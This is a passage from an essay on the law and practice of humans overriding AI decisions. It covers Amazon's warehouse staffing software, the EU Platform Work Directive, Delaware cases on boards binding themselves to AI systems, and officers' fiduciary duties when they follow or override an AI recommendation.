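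Other managers resisted less openly. According to IT之家, Amazon's documents mention overstaffed areas, loopholes and time records altered to hide working hours. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* says managers distrusted the software most when it seemed to leave their own area short of people. Some probably had information the software lacked, and others were probably protecting their own results. Amazon would have had a better chance of telling these two groups apart if managers had been able to refuse openly and give a reason.

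Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations alone were not enough. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* quotes one document that calls hard enforcement "the end goal for 2026". Another document argues that nobody can properly measure an algorithm's accuracy unless people follow it. This argument has some merit, because if a manager ignores advice to move five workers, nobody learns what moving them would have done. But a trial of a few weeks would answer that question, so the need to measure accuracy is a weak reason to take away managers' discretion permanently.

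Amazon told *Business Insider* that the report's premise was wrong. It said that it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the software only gave them better information. It also described one quoted source as an early planning document. The claim about final decisions seems inconsistent with the message about turning enforcement off, which suggests that the software's choices bound managers at one site for at least a short time. The larger plan may well have changed since.

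The company had tried something similar in 2019, when it told managers at one warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, a program that issued new staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. BloombergQuint reports that the managers could override it if they saw something wrong, but were mostly told not to intervene. The former head of the shipping department recalled that the idea was to let the software fail and learn from it. He found this hard to accept because he thought his team would have done better.

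### Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, protects some people who override an AI decision, whether or not the decision was illegal or dangerous. It applies to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through apps. About 43 million people in the EU do such work (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Legal 500's law firm briefing *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that the directive may also cover firms that do not consider themselves gig-work platforms, if they provide services online and use automated systems to organise the work. It probably would not cover an ordinary warehouse.

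Suppose a delivery platform's software withholds a punctuality bonus from every courier in a district where the streets have flooded. Article 10, as published on EUR-Lex, requires the platform to have enough staff to oversee how such decisions affect workers. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions, so one of them could order the bonuses paid. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat an overseer for doing the job.

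Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives its overseers no such job protection. According to National Law Review, the directive also goes further in other ways. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, with workers' representatives taking part. It must give the results to the representatives, and to workers and authorities on request.

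If the oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may include changing the system or no longer using it. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm.

The protection covers only people the platform has put in charge of oversight, and only while they are monitoring the effects on workers. It probably does not cover an overseer who cancels a discount because it loses money, or a dispatcher who refuses to pass on the software's orders. The directive also does not specify how an overseer should prove that an override was the real reason for a dismissal. It makes such a case easier to prove for platform workers, but overseers are usually office staff rather than platform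 workers.

Couriers have different rights. They can demand an explanation of an automated decision and ask the platform to review the more serious ones. The platform must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks, and it may not punish couriers for using these rights. These rights do not include refusing an order, though that may be what a courier needs most. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that workers in the United States and a dozen other countries said bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures had pushed them into accepting unsafe jobs. The directive does forbid platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. A courier whose rating fell after refusing to cycle on ice could use that rule, but only if the courier counts as an employee.

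Most of Europe does not yet have these rules in national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and on that day the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the necessary laws, while eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. A Hungarian news report of 4 December, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), puts the number of countries that have adopted them at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania.

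The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and an employee generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law contains the rule. If a German platform fired an overseer this month for paying the couriers' bonuses, the overseer would have to rely on ordinary German dismissal law. The Commission can take late governments to court. Human Rights Watch notes that the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in adopting whistleblower protections.

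### The argument from answerability

Nearly all these protections depend on the person's job or on the reason for refusing. A general right of refusal would let anyone decline to carry out any AI decision, including one that merely seems unwise. The main argument for it runs as follows:

1. The person who carries out an AI decision may face liability or blame for it.
2. Nobody should have to answer for an act that they could not decline.
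3. So people must be free to decline to carry out AI decisions.

A person who carries out an AI system's decision can be personally liable for some acts. If the system instructs a property manager to enter a tenant's flat and remove the furniture, the manager is personally liable to the tenant, because acting on orders is no defence under § 7.01 of the Restatement. A clerk who pays for overpriced tubing on the system's instructions does not owe the supplier the price, because the contract binds the company.

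A person can be blamed for a decision without being legally liable for it. When an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human closest to it, even one who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that human a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. The 40 dismissed employees will probably blame the manager who handed them the letters. That is unpleasant and may damage the manager's career, but a right of refusal broad enough to prevent all unfair blame would cover most of what employees do.

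The second step depends on what "could not decline" means. An employee who would lose the job by refusing can still refuse, and criminal law rarely excuses someone who falsified accounts to stay employed, because duress usually requires a threat of death or serious injury. The second step may therefore be false as a description of the law. But if the law expects people to refuse and punishes them for complying, it seems unfair to let their employer punish them for refusing.

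Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for an act even if they had no alternative. A clerk who gladly pays a bribe, unaware that a supervisor would have forced the payment anyway, still seems to be to blame. So the second step should cover only people who acted because they could not decline, which still includes most employees who objected and were overruled.

With these corrections, the argument supports a right to refuse acts for which one would be personally accountable. The right covers unlawful acts, most acts that endanger others, and breaches of professional duty, but not the case of the overpriced tubing.

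Defenders of a wider right to refuse have to explain why AI decisions differ from a human manager's orders. A clerk must buy overpriced tubing if the chief operating officer says so, and may get some of the blame, yet few people think clerks should be free to refuse. The usual answer is that the officer has thought about the order, can listen to an objection and will share the blame, whereas perhaps no one has thought about the AI's decision. This difference is real, but instead of a general right of refusal, it justifies a narrower right, under which the clerk could hold the payment until someone with authority has considered the objection. If the officer then confirms the decision, it becomes an ordinary human instruction.

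Holding a payment for an hour does little harm. But software in Amazon's warehouses moved workers every three minutes, and a right to wait for a person's answer would have stopped the system from working as designed. Such a company could let managers hold back only certain moves, such as those that take people away from urgent work.

Another objection is that the company could promise to cover the employee's losses. If money is the only risk, this works fairly well, and many companies already do it. But indemnities tend not to protect employees who have doubts. California requires employers to cover employees' losses from following instructions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. In a criminal case, Delaware's corporation statute lets a company indemnify only someone who had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was illegal. A clerk who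 says "I think this is fraud" and then pays anyway could lose the indemnity by having spoken up. An indemnity also can't keep someone out of prison or restore a medical licence, and it is worth very little if the company goes bankrupt.

People may also refuse for selfish reasons. An officer might decline to sign the AI agent's tubing contract because the previous supplier belonged to a brother-in-law, and a warehouse manager might keep ten idle workers in case the afternoon gets busy. Requiring a written reason would discourage some of this, and the workplace-safety rule already requires good faith and a danger that a reasonable person would recognise. The damage is usually small because the company can ask someone else, unless only one officer can sign.

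## Whether a board may bind itself to an AI system's decisions

Officers take instructions from the board, and employees take them from officers, so a board that gives up its power to overrule an AI system can't delegate that power to anyone else. Suppose the directors of a bicycle-frame maker let an AI system set the price of every frame and promise not to interfere. They may have a sensible reason, such as reassuring shops that suspect directors of arranging discounts for friends, or an investor who thinks the board panics whenever sales dip.

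A board's promise to follow an AI system's decisions is binding only if someone outside the board can enforce it. Software cannot hold rights, so the directors cannot contract with the AI system. They could pass a resolution never to overrule the system, but they could repeal it at their next meeting. For the commitment to bind, either the board has to make it to someone outside the board, such as the software's supplier or a shareholder, or the shareholders have to write it into the charter, the company's founding document.

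### Delegation and abdication

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute places a company's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The board can leave tasks such as setting individual prices to others, but it may not abdicate, which means giving up authority that the law requires it to keep.

Under *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), Delaware courts test for abdication by asking whether an agreement removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment on management matters. In that case, a director had agreed to vote as a group of agents decided, or as an arbitrator decided if the agents could not. The judge struck down that promise. He also struck down the agreement as it applied to directors who had promised nothing, because the shareholders who had put them on the board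 were bound to remove them if they disobeyed. A pact among shareholders to remove any director who votes against an AI system's recommendation would presumably fail for the same reason.

The leading case on delegation is *Grimes v. Donald* (Veasey, 1996). DSC Communications, a telecommunications company, had made its chief executive, James Donald, responsible for its general management. His contract let him leave with up to $20 million if he concluded in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably. A shareholder named Grimes argued that the cost would frighten the directors out of doing their job. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim. The court reasoned that an informed decision to delegate is itself a business judgment, and that most business decisions limit what a company can do next, as when a company builds a brick factory and cannot easily switch to making bottles.

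The court upheld Donald's contract because the board "retains the ultimate freedom to direct the strategy and affairs of the Company". The board could overrule him, though it would have to pay him. The lower court had accepted that a contract might amount to abdication if its practical effect was to stop the board from acting, but $20 million was not enough to have that effect at a company of DSC's size.

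### The Moelis litigation

The day before shares in the investment bank Moelis & Company began trading, its founder, Ken Moelis, had the company sign an agreement requiring his written consent for 18 categories of board action, which covered almost everything a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which tries company disputes, held that the consent requirements violated § 141(a).

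The bank argued that Moelis held only vetoes and could not order the board to do anything. Laster answered that a board in that position resembles a management team whose proposals need someone else's approval. By the same reasoning, if the frame maker's board needs the AI system's approval to change a price, the system has the final say, just as it would if the board had to follow its orders.

The bank also argued that every contract limits a board, so a court has no principled place to draw a line. A company with an exclusive supplier, for example, cannot buy elsewhere, and nobody thinks that illegal. Laster replied that courts can distinguish ordinary commercial contracts from arrangements for governing the company without a formula, just as people can tell a housecat from a lion. He pointed to several signs that this agreement was a governance arrangement. The founder and entities he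 controlled were the only other parties, and the agreement was not part of any commercial deal. It mostly restricted the board rather than the company, and the board could not end it.

An AI pricing contract may be harder to classify. On paper it is a software licence from an unrelated supplier, which looks commercial, but if it obliges the company to charge whatever price the software produces, it also moves management decisions out of the company. The bank's objection is therefore stronger here than it was in *Moelis*, and a court would have to consider how much of the board's authority the contract removes.

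On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the pension fund had sued too late. The agreement was nearly ten years old, and the doctrine of laches bars certain remedies after an unreasonable delay. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the consent requirements were valid. The court also vacated the earlier decision, according to Kister's *Delaware Supreme Court Reins In Moelis on Procedure, Not Policy*, so Laster's analysis is now persuasive authority at most. *Grimes* and several other cases he relied on came from the Supreme Court and still stand.

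The appeal also matters for AI contracts because laches protects an act that is voidable, meaning valid until someone challenges it in time, but not one that is void from the start. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that an act is void only if the company could not lawfully have reached the same result another way. Moelis could have put most of his rights in the charter.

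It is unclear whether a company could do the same for an AI system. Section 141(a) allows a charter to give the board's powers to another "person or persons", and an AI system is not a person. If that leaves no lawful way to bind the board to the system's decisions, a promise to obey the system is void and a shareholder can challenge it at any time. But a charter might achieve much the same result by forbidding the board to change the prices the system sets. In that case the promise is probably only voidable, and shareholders who wait ten years to challenge it will lose.

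### Section 122(18)

Delaware's legislature amended the law before the appeal was decided. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review* describes the amendments, which took effect on 1 August 2024 and responded to *Moelis* and other recent cases. One of them added § 122(18), which lets a company make such promises to its current or future shareholders despite § 141(a). The company may agree not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of persons or bodies named in the contract. It may not promise anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter, and the directors keep their fiduciary duties.

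The frame maker could probably use § 122(18) to promise an investor that it will not depart from the AI system's prices without the investor's consent. This would restrict the board, but the board and the investor could still agree to overrule the system. A contract that required the AI system's own consent would be harder to defend, because the system is not a person and "bodies" in the statute most naturally means groups of people, such as a board or committee.

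A software supplier that owns no shares cannot rely on the section. If it bought a few shares and then claimed the section's protection, a court would have to decide whether the company had really dealt with it as a shareholder. The Supreme Court said nothing of substance about the amendment in the *Moelis* appeal, so these limits remain untested.

### Three pricing clauses

Now suppose the frame maker signs a contract with an ordinary supplier that owns no shares, and agrees to charge the prices the supplier's AI system sets.

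The contract is almost certainly valid if the board may cancel it at any time. Laster cites *Canal Capital v. French* (1992), in which a board hired a firm to manage the company's investments and could cancel the contract whenever it liked. The court found no improper delegation. The frame maker's directors need not review individual prices either, and they may forbid the sales staff to change them, in which case the AI system's prices would bind everyone in the company except the board.

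A board that can revoke the whole arrangement can also correct a single bad price, by revoking the arrangement, setting the price itself and switching the system back on. This is clumsy, and a board that meets every three months may not learn until June that the system halved prices in April. The board would do better to authorise an officer to act between meetings. Revoking the arrangement would not cancel sales already made, because the customers have contracts.

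A clause that requires 90 days' notice is harder to judge. The closest precedent is *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), which concerned a poison pill, a defence that makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the target's board cancels it. Facing a hostile bid, Quickturn's directors barred any newly elected board from cancelling the pill to make a deal with the bidder during its first six months. The Delaware Supreme Court held this invalid because selling the company is so important to shareholders, even though the restriction was temporary and limited the new board in only one respect.

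Pricing bicycle frames is usually less important than selling the company, and companies routinely sign contracts with notice periods longer than 90 days. The frame maker's obligations during the notice period matter more than its length. If the company must keep paying for the software but may set its own prices, it loses only the fees. If it must keep charging the system's prices, and a fault sets them all below cost, it could go bankrupt before the notice period ends.

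The board could still break the contract and pay damages. It has no special right to do so, since Delaware courts have rejected the idea that directors may break a valid contract whenever their duties seem to call for it. But as long as the worst consequence is damages the company can afford, *Grimes* suggests that the board has kept its freedom to decide. The clause is therefore probably valid if it covers only one product line or allows an early exit for serious faults. Its validity is doubtful if it covers all of the company's sales and has no exit.

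The board must also keep control over whether to end the contract early. In the *Bally's* litigation (1997), a company had given a manager uninterrupted control of a casino, its only asset, and could end the contract only if a lawyer advised that keeping it would breach the directors' duties. The judge let a shareholder's challenge proceed because the lawyer would in effect decide instead of the board. In *ACE v. Capital Re* (1999), the court treated a similar term in a merger agreement as probably invalid. A pricing contract that let the board intervene only after an outside auditor, or the AI system itself, had confirmed an error would have the same defect.

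A promise never to revoke would very likely fail, even if the directors had studied the system for a year and concluded that it would always price better than they could. The Court of Chancery rejected the same kind of argument, that the directors had used their judgment in making the promise, in *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979). A foundation's trustees had agreed in advance who would succeed each of them, and later asked the court to declare that the agreement did not bind them. An amicus curiae, an outside adviser whom the court had appointed to oppose the request, argued that the trustees had exercised their authority by making the agreement. The court disagreed and held it invalid. A permanent promise also binds directors whom the shareholders have not yet elected and who never studied the system.

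Limiting the system to prices between, say, $400 and $900 a frame might not help either. In *Field v. Carlisle* (1949), directors let an appraiser fix the terms of a share exchange within an upper and a lower limit, and the court still found that they had bound the company before seeing the result. However, that case concerned the issue of shares, which the statute assigned to the board. A court might be more lenient about a range of retail prices, but probably not if the board bound itself permanently.

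The legislature later relaxed the rule in *Field*, and did the same for mergers, by letting boards tie the terms to facts outside the documents, including another person's determination. A board can probably use an AI valuation model to set terms this way. This would bind the board to one output in one transaction whose terms it had approved, a much narrower commitment than a promise to obey the system from then on.

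### Contracts that are revocable only on paper

A company may have the right to end an AI contract but be unable to afford the termination fee. In *Politan v. Masimo* (2023), a chief executive could claim as much as $1 billion if shareholders replaced two directors, a third of the board. The Court of Chancery let a challenge go ahead because the possible payment may have kept the board from nominating new directors. An AI contract that the frame maker could end at any time, but only for a fee close to the value of the whole company, would be open to the same challenge.

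Dependence on the system is harder to challenge than a fee. If the frame maker dismisses its pricing staff and stops keeping the cost data they used, then two years later the board can still revoke the system's authority, but nobody at the company can price a frame. Under *Grimes*, a court would probably treat this as an ordinary business decision, like making bricks rather than bottles. It may still be a poor decision, and a board that wants to be able to use its power to revoke has to pay to keep an alternative to the system.

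Directors can also give up their judgment without signing anything, by approving whatever the system proposes. In *Sealy Mattress v. Sealy* (1987), the Court of Chancery held that directors could not meet their duty to reach an informed decision on a merger by simply deferring to the controlling shareholder. Deferring to software on a decision of that size would be no better. Directors can avoid this problem for everyday prices by openly delegating them, because the law does not require directors to review each one.

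### Keeping AI systems out of company office

Companies cannot avoid these limits by putting the AI system on the board. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) notes that this rule holds across the United States. Germany has the same rule for both boards of a stock corporation. A German management board must also run the company on its own responsibility, and courts enforce this requirement. In 2012 a Munich court held void a promise by W.E.T., a maker of heated car seats, not to issue new shares without its main investor's consent. A court would probably also hold void a German board's promise to obey an AI system.

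British law gives directors more freedom to bind themselves. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment, but it also permits them to follow an agreement that the company has duly entered into, even if the agreement restricts their later discretion. In *Fulham Football Club v Cabra Estates* (1992), the Court of Appeal held a club's directors to their promise to back a developer's plans for its ground, because they had made it in good faith for the club's benefit. A British board could therefore probably agree to follow an AI system's prices for a fixed term in return for something of value, provided it used independent judgment when deciding to sign.

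In Australia, the obstacle to a board binding itself to an AI system's decisions is its limited power to delegate. Directors may delegate to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person", but Bell (2026), the chief justice of New South Wales, concludes in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that this does not include an AI system. Bell also considers a board that delegates a task to an employee who then uses AI. The directors may be answerable for what the employee does, unless they reasonably believed the employee was reliable and competent. The rule ensures that a person is responsible, but does less to restrict who or what works out the answer.

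Some American legislators want to explicitly ban AI systems from corporate office. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would bar them from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends this month. Idaho and Utah already deny AI systems legal personhood by law, so AI systems there cannot hold any post that only a legal person can hold.

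A ban like Ohio's would change little for directors. It could matter more for officers, because Delaware's statute, for example, does not expressly require them to be natural persons. But a ban on AI systems holding office would not affect the pricing contract, because the frame maker's system holds no office. It could still set every price while a human chief executive signed whatever it produced.

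### SKAI's vote at Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh sovereign wealth fund that holds the state's stakes in the national oil, railway and uranium businesses, has gone further than other large companies in giving AI formal power on its board. In October 2025 it announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined the board as an independent member with a vote. Earlier AI "board members" had less formal power. Bell describes Vital, an algorithm that a Hong Kong investment firm put on its board in 2014, and Aiden Insights, which joined the board of an Emirati company in 2024. Both were observers, and Vital had no vote.

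The human directors can outvote SKAI if the fund follows Kazakhstan's ordinary rules for joint-stock companies, under which each director has one vote and a majority of those present usually decides. On a board of eight people and SKAI, for example, SKAI's vote would decide a question only if the people split four to four. SKAI therefore could not veto a proposal or bind the board on its own.

It is doubtful that the AI system's vote counts, because Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies also reserves board seats for natural persons. The vote may be only advisory unless special rules for the fund provide otherwise. A careful company secretary would make sure that every resolution passes without it. On a Delaware board, the same four-to-four split would defeat the proposal. But a Delaware charter may provide a human tie-breaker, and in *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966) the state's Supreme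 Court upheld an arrangement that gave this role to the company's general counsel.

SKAI may have more influence than its single vote suggests. A director who rejects its recommendation and turns out to be wrong will have to justify that choice, whereas one who follows it can blame the system. If all eight human directors thought this way, SKAI would in effect decide everything. According to Bell, a director who blindly follows another person's direction breaches their duty under Australian law, and it would be odd if blindly following software were acceptable.

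### Whether a better system changes the answer

According to Fagan, Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, argued in a 2024 working paper that boards may delegate decisions to AI but must keep some discretion to overrule it, because otherwise they cannot carry out their fiduciary duties. This fits the Delaware cases well, though "some discretion" leaves room to argue about notice periods and exit fees.

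Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (2026) that nothing should run a firm unless the law can hold it to duties and make it answer for breaking them. He does not rule out AI managers forever. In an earlier article, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2024), he proposed that the law might one day grant AI systems legal personhood and let them manage private firms that are not corporations. Corporations would keep human managers because corporations can do more damage to outsiders.

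Even then, Rhee would have the owners monitor the AI manager, approve certain matters themselves and reserve the power to remove it. Removal is less precise than a veto, and it leaves the owners bound by contracts the AI manager has already made, so the right to approve large transactions in advance may protect them better.

Fagan doubts that human checks will stay necessary. He imagines a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself when the tax code changes. At first the board may need human specialists to check the updates. Once the software outperforms those specialists, he argues, the directors could meet their duties without further human verification. They would only have to make sure it remained better than people, perhaps by checking that it was up to date.

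As an argument against reviewing each decision, this is persuasive. If the system makes fewer mistakes than the specialists, having them check everything costs money and may introduce errors. Directors may delegate such work to people without checking every return, and it is hard to see why they should check better work more closely. (What they may rely on, and how closely they must monitor it, are questions about the duties of care and oversight.)

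The argument does not show that the board can give up its power to overrule the software. A board can trust software completely without promising to use it forever. Fagan's directors still have to check that the software remains superior, and the check is useless if they cannot act when the software fails it. If a new tax law caused the software to get one return in five wrong, a board that had promised never to intervene would have to keep sending out the returns despite knowing about the errors.

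Even when an AI system is better than people at a task, someone still has to decide what the task should be. The frame maker's system may be better than anyone at finding the price that earns the most this year, but the directors may prefer to charge less to win over shops that will still be buying in five years. Choosing between those aims is the kind of management decision that § 141(a) gives to the board.

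Fagan has a further reply, because he expects machines to become better at monitoring too. If a system could judge more reliably than the directors when to overrule the pricing software, the directors' interventions would on average make things worse, and an investor might reasonably want them not to intervene. But before promising not to, the directors would have to be confident that the system would remain more reliable than they are under conditions nobody has seen yet. If they were wrong, the promise could ruin the company, whereas keeping the power to intervene would do little harm as long as they could restrain themselves from using it often.

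If directors cannot bind themselves to the system's decisions, the company can still make intervention harder without ruling it out. Delaware law lets a charter or bylaw require more than a simple majority for a board decision. The frame maker could require four of its five directors to approve any change to one of the system's prices, and to record their reasons. A single director who was nervous about a price, or who wanted to help a friend with a bicycle shop, could not then change it alone.

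## What an officer's duties require when officer and AI system disagree

A company that keeps the power to overrule an AI system usually gives that power to an officer, because the board meets only a few times a year. The officer can err by following a bad decision or by overriding a good one.

Suppose the frame maker's purchasing system picks a new supplier for next year's steel tubing. If the choice is sound, the company saves $3 million. If the supplier collapses, production stops and the company loses $12 million. The chief operating officer can let the order go ahead, or override it and stay with the old supplier, with no gain or loss to the company.

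### When an override pays

A sound order earns $3 million and an unsound one loses $12 million, so the officer should follow the system only if it is right more than four times as often as it is wrong, which means a chance of error below 20%. At exactly 20%, the expected gain (80% of $3 million) and the expected loss (20% of $12 million) are both $2.4 million.

The system errs in 5% of its decisions, so the officer should normally follow it. But this supplier has asked for an unusually large deposit, which may mean it is short of cash. Suppose such a warning sign appears in 60% of the system's unsound decisions and 10% of its sound ones. The proportions are easier to see in whole numbers, so imagine 1,000 orders of this size, though a bicycle maker would never place that many.

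| | Sound decisions | Unsound decisions | Total | Result of following them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 95 | 30 | 125 | $75m loss |
| No warning sign | 855 | 20 | 875 | $2,325m gain |
| All decisions | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | $2,250m gain |

The sign appears in 125 decisions, of which 30, or 24%, are unsound. That is above 20%, so the officer should override. Following the system whenever the sign appears would lose $600,000 on average. Yet in 95 of the 125 overrides, or 76%, the officer will turn down an order that would have made money. Most warnings are false alarms because the system rarely errs, even though an error is almost five times as likely when the sign appears.

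Small changes in the system's accuracy can change whether the officer should override it. If the system erred in 4% of its decisions, the same sign would bring the chance of error to exactly 20%, and the officer could either override or defer. An officer who learned to distrust large deposits may keep overriding the system after a better version has made that a mistake.

The officer may also have time to run a credit check before the offer expires. If the check could settle whether the supplier is sound, the company could accept the good orders and reject the bad ones. After a warning sign, a perfect check is worth up to $2.28 million more than overriding. Without a warning sign, it is worth only about $274,000 more than following the system. The officer should therefore treat the deposit as a reason to investigate, and override if there is no time or the answer stays unclear.

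### Judging an override by its result

A company that scores managers by the share of their overrides that prove right would give this officer a score of 24%. Scoring every decision does not help much, because a manager who never overrides is right 95% of the time, while one who overrides whenever the sign appears is right 88.5% of the time. The second manager would get the worse score despite earning the company $75 million more over 1,000 decisions.

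Scoring by money would fix this in principle, because it counts a prevented $12 million loss at its full value. But a manager may see only a few warning signs in a year. Even if the signs justify overriding eight flagged orders, there is about an 11% chance that all eight orders were sound. The company also often never learns how a cancelled order would have turned out. It would do better to pool results from many managers to find which signs predict errors, then assess each manager on whether they noticed and investigated those signs.

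Courts have a harder task because they usually see a single case that went badly. A judge who knows that the supplier collapsed may see the deposit as an obvious warning sign, even though three in four such deposits turn out to be harmless. Shareholders are also more likely to sue over a $12 million loss than over $3 million the company never earned.

In *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery explained why it does not hold managers liable merely because a risk turned out badly. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies and benefit when each one takes worthwhile risks. A manager who might have to pay for every loss but gets little of the gain would avoid those risks. The same reasoning applies to overrides. An officer who feared a lawsuit and overrode the purchasing system at a 10% chance of error would cost the company $1.5 million on average each time.

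### Following a bad decision

In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court held that corporate officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. An officer breaches the duty of care only through gross negligence, which Delaware courts describe in terms close to reckless indifference. An officer who notices the deposit, phones two of the supplier's other customers and then lets the order go ahead has not been grossly negligent, even if the supplier fails in March. An officer who notices it and asks nobody is at greater risk of liability, because a few phone calls might have saved the company $12 million.

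An officer cannot question an AI system as they would a purchasing manager. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, points out that managers may not know what data a system used, whether that data was complete or which alternatives the system considered. He concludes that they must examine its output critically in light of what else they know. That seems achievable without technical training. The chief operating officer can ask whether the system had access to the supplier's accounts, and whether anyone in purchasing has heard anything about the firm.

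The Federal Court of Australia made similar remarks in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case about the directors and officers of the casino company Star Entertainment. According to Petrin, the court did not object to directors using AI to navigate board papers, but it warned them not to let AI summaries replace careful reading and said that the volume of paper was no excuse. These remarks were not needed to decide the case, and they concern preparation for board meetings. An officer who receives forty orders a day can draw from them only the general lesson that having too many orders to read is a weak defence unless the company has openly delegated the small ones.

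Good faith is a separate requirement. In the *Disney* litigation (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that managers act in bad faith if they consciously disregard their responsibilities. An honest mistake about the supplier is far from bad faith. But an officer who expects the supplier to fail, and approves the order anyway because following the system protects their job, has put their own interests ahead of the company's.

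The business judgment rule protects an officer who considered the order and chose to follow the system. Delaware courts have generally assumed that the rule covers officers, though there is little case law on officers. Other states may differ. In *FDIC v. Perry* (2012), a federal court in California refused to apply that state's version of the rule to a bank's former chief executive. If the officer signed the order unread, the rule can protect only the earlier decision to let the system choose suppliers, and a court would then look at how the officer supervised the system.

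### Overriding a good decision

The business judgment rule applies more easily to an override than to accepting the system's decision, because a person has clearly made a decision. If an officer keeps the old supplier instead of switching to the one the system chose, a Delaware court will not normally ask whether the system's choice was better. The officer loses this protection if their brother-in-law owns the old supplier.

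An officer could also lose it by cancelling the order without looking at why the system placed it. A properly informed officer would surely consider the decision of a system that is right 95% of the time, but need not agree with it. A note such as "cheapest bid, but the supplier wants half the money in advance and two customers report late deliveries" would show that the officer had weighed the system's decision.

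Petrin suggests that failing to use AI at all may one day breach the duty of care, once its use is common and it clearly produces better results. No court appears to have held this. The argument is most plausible for tasks such as screening payments for fraud, where a company can count the errors, and less so for choosing a supplier, where it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Even if courts accepted it, overriding one decision for a stated reason is very different from refusing to use the tool.

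A suit over a mistaken override would be hard to win because the shareholder would have to prove that an order the company never placed would have saved $3 million. An override rarely breaches the duty of good faith unless the officer acts out of spite or to make the system look bad.

### Exculpation under § 102(b)(7)

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a charter exculpate directors and senior officers, meaning that they don't have to pay damages for breaching the duty of care. The legislature passed it in 1986, after the *Van Gorkom* decision alarmed directors, and extended it to senior officers in 2022. A charter cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law.

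A charter also cannot exculpate officers from claims by the company itself, or from claims that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. If the chief operating officer carelessly follows the system and the company loses $12 million, the claim belongs to the company because it suffered the loss, so exculpation does not protect the officer. The same is true of the $3 million lost through a careless override. A charter can, however, protect directors who carelessly approved the system from these claims.

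Exculpation helps an officer mainly when shareholders sue for harm to themselves, for example because a finance chief carelessly sent them an AI system's wrong profit forecast before a merger vote. In a suit by or on behalf of the company, Delaware law lets the company reimburse an officer's legal costs but generally not the damages, although insurance may cover those.

### Relying on an AI system as one would on an expert

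Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside advisers, if the company chose the advisers with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the advisers' expertise. A board that relies on an engineer's report when it buys a factory has this protection even if the engineer was wrong.

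Petrin considers AI tools to be outside such provisions. Their wording supports him, because an AI system is not an officer, an employee or any other "person". A director could argue that the system's output becomes a company record once someone saves it. That argument might work for a list of last year's purchases, but a prediction that a supplier will survive the winter is not a record in any ordinary sense.

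Directors also have weaker grounds for relying on an AI system than on an engineer. They can usually tell what an engineer is qualified to judge, and an engineer who strays into tax law will probably say so. An AI system that is excellent at comparing steel prices may be poor at judging solvency, yet give both answers in the same confident tone. An engineer also has a licence and a reputation to lose, which gives directors an independent reason to trust the engineer's report.

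Directors can still rely on a person who has checked the system. For example, the head of purchasing might compare a year of the system's choices with what happened to the suppliers and report the results to the board. Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, accepts that directors may rely on officers, experts and vendors in this way, but says they must understand what they are relying on and revisit it periodically. His view is compatible with Petrin's, since directors are protected when they rely on the people who vouch for the system. If the head of purchasing merely forwards the output and the directors know it, their protection is doubtful.

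The protection has limits even for human advice. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court said shareholders could overcome it by showing, for example, that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. A report from an engineer or an AI system would not protect directors who knew that the supplier had just missed its own payroll.

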